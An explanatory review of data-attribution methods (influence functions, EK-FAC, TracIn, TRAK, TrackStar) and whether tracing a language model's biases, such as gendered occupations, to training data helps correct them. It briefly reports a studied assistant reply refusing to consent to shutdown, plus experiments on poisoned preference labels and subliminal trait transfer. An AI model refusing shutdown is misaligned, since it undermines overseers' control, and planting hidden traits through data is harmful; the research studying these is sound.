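# Does knowing where a model's biases came from make them easier to correct?

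## What does it mean to know where a bias came from?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Its habits form during training rather than being written by hand. In training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers (the model's weights) to fit large amounts of text and feedback. Some of the resulting habits are stable enough to count as dispositions, such as flattering users, overusing a phrase, or associating certain groups of people with certain jobs. A bias, in the broad sense, is a disposition that the model's developers or users do not want.

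Developers who find a bias can look for its provenance, meaning where the training material behind it came from: documents, datasets, annotators, other models, rewards or training stages. They can then change something at the source, or they can leave the source alone and train the finished model towards better behaviour. Many researchers expect finding the source to help. Whether it does depends on what "knowing the source" means and on what makes one correction better than another.

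### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists a typical current training sequence: pretraining, midtraining, extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The last three stages are called post-training.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of general text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more selective mix. A bias can enter because the text contains it or because of what somebody left out.

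Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts paired with good answers and trains it to imitate them. The model can pick up whatever the writers of those answers tend to do, and those writers are often other models.

In preference training, human or automated annotators compare two answers and mark the better one. Some methods train the model directly on these comparisons. Others first train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the annotators would. If the annotators share a preference for answers that agree with the user or reflect a stereotype, training pushes the model toward those answers.

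In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model or automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A bias can enter whenever answers score higher for something the score's designers did not intend to reward.

### One bias, several possible sources

A language model asked for a story about a nurse may make the nurse a woman. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) measured this kind of bias in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 after pretraining and after each step of post-training. The prompts asked for stories about workers and gave their occupation and education but not their gender. A second model then classified the worker's gender in each of 9,600 stories. The odds that the worker was a woman were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist. Across all 15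 occupations, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times the pretrained model's level after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The margins of error of these three figures overlap heavily, so the evidence that the odds rose after pretraining is much stronger than the evidence that they kept rising with each later step.

Most American nurses are women, and Gadhia and colleagues treat US labour statistics as a point of reference, not a target. Someone has to decide what share of nurses a model should portray as women before its habit of doing so counts as a bias.

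Word frequency in the training data is the obvious place to look for the source of a bias. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) searched Dolma, the pretraining corpus of the older model OLMo 7B, for 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as each. Only 28 occupations leaned female. The pretrained model's stories followed these proportions and somewhat exaggerated them. But the speech-translation models in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reproduced the general masculine skew of their training data without following it term by term. The counts for a single word such as "nurse" may therefore be a poor guide to how a model genders that word.

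A bias can also come from the filters used to select training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven common filters over web text and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. One list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia removed more of the mentions of Western men (15.1%) than of Western women (12.7%). They trained no model on the filtered text, so the effect on a model's story about a nurse is a guess. A bias that comes from filtering is hard to trace because the documents that would explain it are missing from the training set.

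Annotators are another possible source of bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and one mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns signalled a gender. They flipped a growing share of the preference labels towards the stereotype, trained ordinary reward models on those labels, and used the reward models to choose the answers for fine-tuning. The resulting models gave more stereotyped job advice and more stereotyped film recommendations, although the altered labels concerned only jobs.

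A reward model may add its own bias even when the annotators are careful. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) examined five leading reward models. The models tended to score stereotype-breaking sentences higher than stereotyped ones for race and religion, but did the reverse for gender and occupation. These tendencies cancel out in an overall score, so a developer who checked only that score would find almost no bias.

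Lastly, the training text may come from an older model. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies, had it write new ones from the openings of the originals, and trained it on the results, repeating the process for five rounds. Their index of how unequally the model recognises men's and women's professions rose from 13.18 to 19.38, and its bias towards recognising female nurses over male ones grew. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved over the same rounds. This is weak evidence that the model was otherwise getting better, because they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42 to 32. When the model worked from sample biographies instead of openings, the index rose to 18.82 and then fell back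 to 13.45.

An older model can also pass on a trait that its text does not show, an effect known as subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu instructed one model to love a certain animal, had it paraphrase unrelated text, and trained another model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Where the effect does occur, reading the training text will not reveal the source of the trait.

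### A record, an estimate and a test

"We know where it came from" can mean three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Knowing where a bias came from can mean having a record showing which datasets went in, who labelled them, which filters ran, and how often certain words occur. Gadhia and colleagues compiled one for the roughly 2.1 million prompt-and-answer pairs in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. Words for women outnumber words for men by 7.7%, while mentions of most of the 15 occupations lean male. Neither finding explains why the odds more than doubled at that stage. Such a record shows a developer what went into the model, but not how it affected the model.

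Knowing where a bias came from can mean having a statistical estimate of how training data influenced it. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines data attribution as measuring the influence of each piece of training data on a chosen behaviour. A piece can be a single token (a word or fragment), an example, a group of examples or a whole domain. The ideal way to measure one example's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. This is impractical for millions of documents, so methods such as influence functions approximate the answer from the trained model.

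Knowing where a bias came from can also mean having tested for a cause through counterfactual retraining, which involves changing some of the data, training again, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The experiment with flipped labels is a test of this kind. The word counts in Dolma show only a correlation.

Even a causal test answers only the question it was designed to answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three such questions. Let *f* be the measured behaviour, such as the share of nurse stories that include a woman, and let θ be the trained weights.

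- Removing a document *z* asks for *f*(θ without *z*) − *f*(θ).
- Reweighting it asks for the slope ∂*f*/∂ε at ε = 0, where the document counts 1 + ε times instead of once.
- Replacing the data mixture *w* with *w*′ asks for *f*(θ under *w*′) − *f*(θ under *w*).

An estimate for one of these does not support a conclusion about another, and adding up the scores of single documents does not give the effect of the group. This matters most when a source is diffuse, meaning spread thinly over much of the data. For example, no single sentence about a nurse has much effect, but a great many together might. A sparse source, meaning a small set of examples that drives the behaviour, is easier to target.

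### What a developer can do

| Correction | In the nurse case | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Take out documents that push towards female nurses and retrain | Which documents matter |
| Reweight | Keep the documents but count them less | Which documents matter, and roughly how much |
| Rewrite | Change names and pronouns so that more nurses are men | Which passages carry the association |
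| Penalise | Keep the text, but add a term to the training objective that makes the stereotyped word less likely | Which words carry it |
| Add counterweight data | Mix in more stories about male nurses | The bias; its source may help in choosing the amount |
| Change the reward | Stop rewarding the stereotyped answer | Which rating or score favours it |
| Unlearn | Alter the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never met certain data | Which data to target |
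| Fine-tune generically | Train further on examples of even-handed answers | Nothing about the source |

The operation alone does not determine whether a correction uses provenance. Deleting documents is a provenance-informed correction if a team chose them because an attribution method identified them. If the team instead deletes every document in which "nurse" and "she" appear in the same sentence, it is using a content filter, which selects text by what it contains without measuring its effect on the model.

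Five measures can show whether a bias is easier to correct. The first two are how much the bias shrinks and how much time and computing the correction takes, including the search for the source. Deleting a thousand documents is quick, but finding the right thousand may take weeks of computing.

The third criterion is side effects. A correction can reduce a model's general ability or replace one fault with another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that avoiding stereotypes more strongly can make a model fit the context less well. The fourth is whether the correction spreads to situations that nobody tested. If a bias spreads from job advice to film recommendations, the correction needs to reach both. The last is whether the correction survives further training. Matlin and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour suppressed by unlearning can return when the model trains on independent facts, so measuring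 only right after the correction is not enough.

### The assumption and the case against it

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) state the assumption most fully in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They criticise a "fix it in post" mentality, named after film-makers' habit of leaving mistakes to be fixed in editing. When a model misbehaves, they argue, developers ask how to fine-tune the behaviour away and seldom ask why it developed. One example is the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO" until OpenAI began secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the outputs more varied but left the underlying bias in place. Another example is Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas. After years of failed repairs, Google stopped it from recognising primates altogether.

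Both stories describe shallow patches, but neither includes a repair at the source, so they cannot show that one would have worked better. The more general argument is that each stage of training can amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, so corrections remain guesswork unless someone traces its causes through those stages. Thaler and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their counts and recommend working on the data, because they consider later mitigation costly and insufficient.

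A developer can have a complete record of the training data and still not know what to change. Biderman and colleagues also describe an open problem that shows this. Suppose a developer wants an image model to draw women in each profession at the rate in the labour statistics. Training on images with that same share of women does not produce that rate, and no known training method does.

Some engineers object that experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving, and some safety researchers object that deployment will not wait for deeper understanding. The reply to both is that patches are sometimes necessary but brittle. For instance, fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training.

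A simpler objection is that a fix need not resemble the cause. A surgeon can set a broken bone without knowing how the patient fell. The pretrained version of OLMo 7B wrote too few women into most occupations, much as its corpus did. After post-training on far less data, the final version wrote too many, even though nobody had changed the original corpus. Yet Thaler and colleagues found that traditionally male jobs still gained the fewest women. Post-training easily shifted the average but did not remove the stereotype, so the example gives some support to both sides.

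The flipped-label experiment supports the same conclusion as the surgeon example. Gaebler and colleagues also built rewards from a list of separately scored criteria. One criterion could penalise treating comparable people differently, but none could encode which gender belonged in which job. With these rewards, job recommendations changed little however much bias the labels contained, and the researchers didn't have to find the altered labels.

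Knowing what caused a bias can also fail to show how to correct it. The source may be too widely spread through the data to remove, or it may be text worth keeping, such as accurate reporting about nurses. Matlin and colleagues point out that changing the data can help even when the explanation that prompted the change is wrong.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a team traces the nurse habit to 10,000 documents, deletes them, retrains the model, and finds the habit weaker. To conclude that the tracing helped, the team needs at least three comparisons.

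The team should run three comparisons. The first is to delete 10,000 random documents and retrain, because a smaller dataset and a fresh run can shift the result by themselves. The second is to delete 10,000 documents found by a simple word search and retrain. If this works as well as tracing, the documents mattered but the tracing added nothing. The third is to leave the data alone and do generic fine-tuning, as most developers would otherwise do, using the same total resources as the traced correction. The team should then measure all the resulting models on all five yardsticks, over repeated runs where possible.

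The matched budget is the easiest condition for experiments to skip. Matlin and colleagues, who want attribution to guide the choice of pretraining data, write that their position fails if criteria derived from attribution do not beat less compute-intensive selectors on new data at equal total compute. That total includes the compute used for discovery.

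## How is a behaviour traced to its training data?

Most tracing methods try to estimate, with little computation, how a model would behave if its developers had trained it without one particular example. Researchers call this the leave-one-out question. Answering it directly takes one extra training run per example. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text. Testing each passage directly would take 365 million training runs of that size, and few organisations can afford even one.

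Retraining is also noisy. Two runs on identical data end with somewhat different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. Deng and colleagues warn that this randomness can hide the effect of a single example. One remedy is to average over several models, which multiplies the computation required.

### The influence function

Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s to calculate how much one observation changes an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks. The method calculates how the trained model would change if a training example's weight changed by a tiny amount, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely.

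Let *z*₁ to *z*ₙ be the training examples and θ the model's weights. The loss *L*(*z*, θ) is a number that is high when a model with weights θ predicts *z* badly. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that make the average loss as small as possible:

*R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ)

The derivation then takes four steps.

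1. **Reweight the example.** Add a small extra weight ε to one example *z*, and let θ̂(ε) be the weights that minimise *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). Each example starts with weight 1/*n*, so ε = −1/*n* removes *z* altogether.

2. **Use the minimum.** At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero. With many weights, the slope becomes a gradient, written ∇, which lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases. So ∇*R*(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

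3. **Solve for the change in the weights.** Call that change Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂. For a small Δ, the new gradient of *R* is roughly the old gradient plus *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. It records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The old gradient is zero, because θ̂ was already a minimum. Dropping the products of ε and Δ, which are tiny, leaves Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

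4. **Carry the change through to the behaviour.** As before, *f*(θ) is the measured behaviour, which must vary smoothly with the weights. It changes by about ∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀΔ, where the ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (a dot product). Setting ε = −1/*n* gives the predicted effect of removing *z*:

*f*(θ̂ without *z*) − *f*(θ̂) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

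The last factor, ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), measures how strongly *z* pulls on the weights and in which direction. The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, adjusts that pull for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other examples. One example can move the weights a long way in directions where the others constrain them little, but only slightly where many examples hold them in place and the average loss curves sharply. The factor ∇*f*(θ̂) converts the movement into a change in behaviour.

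Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace errors in a model trained on hospital records. They deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten from a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a classifier to predict readmission. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature marking a child. But for one misclassified child, the influence scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next patient's. The method found the source even though it was only four records. However, the scores can rank only patients who are in the data, so a developer would still have to work out that the underlying problem was the 20 missing children.

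### A worked example

Fitting an average to the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 is simple enough to check by hand. Let θ be a single number, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(*x* − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 2. The slope of the loss at a number *x* is θ − *x*, which is −8 for the 10. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so *H* = 1. The measured behaviour is the mean itself, so ∇*f* = 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 changes the mean by (1/5) × (−8) = −1.6. The true change is −2, because the remaining numbers are all 0.

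The formula falls short because it still divides by five when only four numbers remain. This error is negligible when removing one document from a corpus of millions, but not when removing a large group.

The values 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 have a mean of 4. Each 10 has a slope of −6 and a predicted effect of −1.2, so the summed prediction for removing both is −2.4, but the true change is −4. Exact leave-one-out retraining would also underestimate the change. Removing one 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2.5, a change of −1.5, and doubling that gives only −3. Each 10 seems less important than it is because the other remains in the data and keeps the mean high.

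A stereotype that recurs in ten thousand documents may behave like the pair of 10s. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured the problem in simple classifiers on five datasets by removing groups of similar examples making up 0.25% to 25% of the data. The sum of the examples' estimated influences usually underestimated a group's true effect, sometimes badly, but it ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. They also constructed cases in which this pattern fails, so an accurate ranking isn't guaranteed on other data.

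Their analysis also explains the error in the example. Recalculating the Hessian without the removed group means dividing the two 10s' combined slope of −12 by three instead of five, which gives exactly −4. This correction, called a "one-step Newton" approximation, is always exact for squared error, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group.

For added data, by contrast, the formula overestimates the effect. If two 10s are added to 0, 0 and 0, it predicts that the mean will rise by 10/3 for each, or about 6.7 in total, but the mean rises only to 4. A developer who adds up single scores will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of deleting similar documents and overestimate the effect of adding similar counterweights. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples, which grows when both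 affect the measured behaviour in the same way. This term corrects for curvature in the behaviour *f*, whereas the Newton step corrects for the changed Hessian. In the example above, *f* has no curvature, so the pairwise term would be zero and the error would remain.

### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. It may not even have an inverse, because many different settings of a large network's weights fit the data equally well and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

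The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix with no negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the formula then describes how the present model would shift if it fitted *z* slightly better while its weights and outputs stayed close to where they are, rather than describing a model retrained from scratch. The next section covers how well this matches real retraining.

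Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the formula to models with up to 52 billion weights. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer of the network separately. For each layer, EK-FAC builds the curvature from two matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, as if the two were independent. It then uses sampled gradients to correct the amount of curvature in each direction defined by those matrices. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature table has 256 trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores 48 million numbers.

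The team fits these matrices once per model, after which combining them with ∇*f* for a new behaviour takes little compute. Most of the compute then goes into calculating ∇*L*(*z*) for every training document considered. Covering a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work in two ways. They either ran a word search first and scored only the 10,000 sequences that best matched the query, or scanned an unfiltered sample of at least 10 million sequences and compressed many queries so that they could share each training gradient. They also left out the attention layers, which move information between words.

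One query was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training sequences only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the model with 52 billion weights, they were related to the reply in theme, and the most influential was a passage from a novel in which the computer Hal does not want its crew to leave.

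EK-FAC can also estimate whether sources are sparse or diffuse. In the queries tested, influence was concentrated but still spread over a great many documents. On a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence. Across eight queries on the largest model, no single sequence was estimated to raise the probability of the completion by a factor of 2.7 or more.

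### Following the training run

The crudest approximation, called gradient similarity, ignores curvature and sets *H* to the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The score is then the dot product of two gradients, and it measures whether a training step on *z* would also improve the model on the query.

TracIn applies the same idea along the whole training run. If a step of size η on example *z* changes the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*, θ), the loss on a query *z*′ falls by about η∇*L*(*z*′, θ)ᵀ∇*L*(*z*, θ). *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sums these amounts over all the steps that used *z* to get its score. In the idealised version, which uses the actual change in loss at each step, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss.

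Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version uses saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇*L*(*z*, θᵢ)ᵀ∇*L*(*z*′, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the weights at checkpoint *i*. Using this sum means assuming that training used each example once between checkpoints, and that gradients at a checkpoint can stand in for those at the actual step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that this shortcut may make the estimates less accurate. The results also depend on which checkpoints are used. Garima and colleagues planted wrong labels in a set of photographs, and found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint but more of the mislabelled trucks with the 150th.

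TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out. If the data contain two 10s, TracIn gives each full credit for the training steps it caused, even though removing only one would have less effect. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage when data contain near copies. It is an advantage for explaining how a model came to behave as it does, but for a developer deciding what to delete, credit for past steps is only indirect evidence about the next training run.

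Later training can undo an early step or build on it, and TracIn ignores this. Unrolling methods do not. Suppose *z* gets a little extra weight, and let δₜ be the resulting shift in the model's weights by step *t*, per unit of extra weight. Then:

δₜ₊₁ = (*I* − η*H*ₜ)δₜ − η∇*L*(*z*, θₜ)

The last term is the new shift that *z* adds, and it appears only at steps that use *z*. The bracket, where *I* is the identity matrix, shows how training on everything else shrinks or enlarges the earlier shift. Without the curvature *H*ₜ, the equation is close to TracIn. If every step uses all the data and training has converged to a minimum, δ stops changing and the equation gives the influence function, −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

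SOURCE simplifies the calculation by dividing the training run into a few stretches and treating gradients and curvature as constant within each. MAGIC works backwards through the actual run to calculate the derivative itself. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) expect both methods to come closer to the leave-one-out effect, but they left them out of their comparison because the methods scale poorly to many queries.

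### Many small runs or one large index

Datamodels go back to retraining, but on random subsets. A researcher trains many models, each on a different part of the data, and records the behaviour of each. A simple regression then predicts the behaviour from which examples were present:

*f*(*S*) ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over the examples *i* in subset *S*

The weight *w*ᵢ is the average amount that example *i* adds when combined with many different sets of other data. For the numbers 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, there are ten ways to choose three. The mean of each choice is 10/3 times the number of 10s in it, so the regression fits perfectly and correctly predicts 0 when both 10s are removed. But it needed ten "training runs" for only five numbers. Chang and colleagues count such methods among the most accurate, but rule them out for pretraining because they require too much computation.

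TRAK needs far fewer models. It approximates a trained network with a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. A random projection compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to thousands while roughly preserving dot products, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. Researchers designed TRAK around classification, and it measures how far the right answer scores above the alternatives. Chang and colleagues found that it performed poorly when they used it to search 19.6 million sentences instead of 300 per query.

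They built TrackStar for that scale. It processes each gradient in five steps:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already recorded, so that a few extreme weights do not dominate.
2. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Correct for curvature, estimated from the compressed gradients themselves.
4. Reduce the directions that all the queries share.
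5. Scale the result to length one.

The score is the dot product of the processed gradients of a document and a query. Without the final scaling, long and irrelevant documents often ranked highest. The team processed all 365 million passages of C4 (160 billion tokens) and stored the results in an 87-terabyte index. After that, each new query only requires computing its gradient and searching the index.

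Because TrackStar scales every gradient to length one, its scores measure how closely a document's gradient matches the query's in direction, but not how large the document's effect is. The scores can be used to list candidate documents for deletion, but their sum does not predict how much deleting those documents would reduce the behaviour.

| Method | What its score estimates | Work needed for one more behaviour |
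|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | The effect of removing this example | Measure the behaviour in every retrained model |
| EK-FAC | How the present model would shift if this example counted slightly more | Another pass over the training gradients, unless queries share one |
| TracIn | How much training steps on this example helped | A query gradient at each checkpoint, and training gradients if nobody kept them |
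| SOURCE and MAGIC | The effect of a slightly different weight in this particular run | Much of the calculation again |
| Datamodels | The average effect across random subsets of the data | Measure the behaviour in the existing models and refit |
| TRAK | The effect of removal in a linear stand-in for the model | A query gradient and a search |
| TrackStar | How closely a document's pull matches the behaviour | A query gradient and a search |

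### From one output to a behaviour

In most of these examples, *f* was the model's performance on a single piece of text. A disposition shows itself across many prompts, so the developer needs a set of queries that represent it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for abstention, the habit of declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They assembled 300 questions, most of them unanswerable or based on a false premise, and paired each with a refusal. Their target was the average log-likelihood of the refusals:

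*f*(θ) = (1/*M*) Σⱼ (1/*T*ⱼ) Σₜ log *p*(token *t* of refusal *j* | question *j* and the tokens before *t*)

*M* is the number of queries and *T*ⱼ is the number of tokens in refusal *j*. Dividing by *T*ⱼ stops long refusals from getting more weight than short ones. A positive influence score predicts that the model would become more likely to produce these refusals if the training example were given more weight in training.

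One query is how long it will be before AI takes over the world. In one training example with a positive score, the request is for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer is a refusal. In another with a negative score, the question is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer compares them anyway.

Using 300 queries instead of one takes little extra compute. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the developer can merge all the queries into one and search the training data once.

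The log-likelihood is still a stand-in for the behaviour. For example, measuring the share of nurse stories that include a woman requires the model to write whole stories, which are then classified, and this procedure gives no gradient for the formula. A developer would have to use the probability of certain words instead, and check separately that it rises and falls with the share. Luo and colleagues judged their retrained models by how often they actually declined unanswerable questions.

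If *f* is only the log-probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", high scores may go to any text that teaches the model about hospitals, reported speech or pronouns. Subtracting the log-probability of "he" removes much of this effect. Sindlinger and colleagues used the same kind of contrast with sentence pairs like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training text by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, so equal support for both cancels out. Another approach, covered in a later section, replaces output probabilities with a direction in the model's internal activity.

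### How the queries change the answer

Two developers studying the same bias in the same model can get different lists of documents because they wrote different queries. One reason is that phrasing shared across queries affects the ranking. Chang and colleagues found that when all the queries follow a template, text resembling the template tends to rank highest. TrackStar therefore gives less weight to the directions that queries have in common, about 1,000 of the 65,536. Without a correction like this, 300 prompts beginning "Write a story about a nurse" could retrieve pages about creative writing.

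Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had a sizeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. When the order was reversed, influence fell to nearly zero. If this holds for gender, a query with "nurse" in the prompt and "she" in the completion will find sentences such as "the nurse took off her coat" but miss "she trained as a nurse". Capturing the whole association would require queries in both orders.

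It also matters whether the queries contain the answer the model gives or the one it should give. Chang and colleagues searched for the training passages behind 1,592 wrong answers to factual questions. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also true. For instance, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, where the answer key had "comedian". A search based on the answer key might have missed those passages. Someone looking for the source of a bias should therefore trace the biased output itself.

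A strong habit can also be hard to detect in the gradients. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual loss, −log *p*, with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of the next token. The two gradients point the same way, but the usual one is only 1 − *p* times as large, or a hundredth of the size for a word the model predicts with 99% confidence. So in an average over many queries, those in which the model shows the habit most confidently may count least. Gradients from training documents shrink in the same way. In one test with invented facts, switching to the negative log-odds moved a document that taught the relevant fact from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first, partly because the evidence is in only a few of a document's words. A later section covers scores for single words.

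A query can find sources only in the training stage it searches. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant but calculated influence in pretrained models. They therefore say their results show how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave it. Luo and colleagues scored only the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Most of the increase in Olmo 3's odds of a female worker came at that stage, so a search of its pretraining corpus alone could return plausible documents about nurses but miss the data behind most of the increase.

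## How reliable is the tracing?

An influence score predicts the outcome of a training run that hasn't been carried out. Researchers can check these predictions on small models by retraining. On large models they usually use a test that needs less compute, such as checking whether documents they planted in the training data score highly. The results vary a good deal with the method, the behaviour and the test.

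### A formula for a different question

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the model is at the single lowest point of its loss, which is rarely true of large networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much this matters in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They deleted training examples one at a time, continued training without the deleted example, and compared the measured changes with the predicted ones. They mainly used rank correlation for the comparison, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

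For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For a much larger classifier trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15.

The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the measure it was checked against was also unreliable. When the team trained the same model for two more passes through all the photographs, without removing any, its loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of one photograph in 1.2 million.

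Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between the formula and retraining into five parts:

1. **Starting point.** Retraining starts from random weights, but the formula starts from the trained ones.
2. **Damping.** The constant that makes the curvature matrix invertible also holds the new weights close to the old ones.
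3. **Unfinished training.** If the original run stopped early, retraining can change the model simply by training it for longer.
4. **Extrapolation.** The formula extends a straight line from a tiny change in weight to a full removal.
5. **Inversion.** Software only approximates the inverse of the curvature matrix.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network Bae and colleagues tried, including a small language model. These three arise because the formula describes a small shift in the present model rather than a model retrained from scratch, not because of a mistake in the calculation. They named this shift the proximal Bregman response function and measured it directly, by training the finished model to do worse on one example while penalising other changes. Across five image classifiers, influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.99 with the measured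 shift, but only −0.08 to 0.12 with the effect of retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues show that the scores are still useful for finding mislabelled examples. Their value for correcting a bias probably depends on the method of correction. The formula is bad at predicting the effect of deleting documents and training a new model, but it is better suited to predicting the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model. Even then, the error from extrapolation rose sharply as the researchers removed more examples, and a stereotype may come from thousands of them.

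### Runs that differ by chance

Retraining on the same data can produce different models, so Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should predict how a deletion changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a small regression problem, they found a training example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more. A deletion could likewise leave the average share of female nurses in models' outputs unchanged but make the share from any one retrained model harder to predict.

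The influence function can also be derived without assuming that the training loss has a single minimum, by treating it as an approximation to unrolling a long training run. This derivation justifies its use in neural networks better than the original one does.

The scores can depend on chance. *f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling the training data was enough to change the results of influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. In one comparison, the same example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a further complication in reinforcement learning, where changing one example also changes the data that the model later generates and learns from.

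Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the part of the error that a better method could remove from the part that it could not. Let *f* be the behaviour measured after retraining, *f̂* the prediction, and E the average over many training runs. Then:

E[(*f̂* − *f*)²] = (*f̂* − E[*f*])² + E[(*f* − E[*f*])²]

The first term on the right is the method's own error. The second is the variation between runs on the same data, which no method can trace to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variation by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples, and ask how that particular run would have ended with different data. Their method, MAGIC, calculates the influence function for that run exactly.

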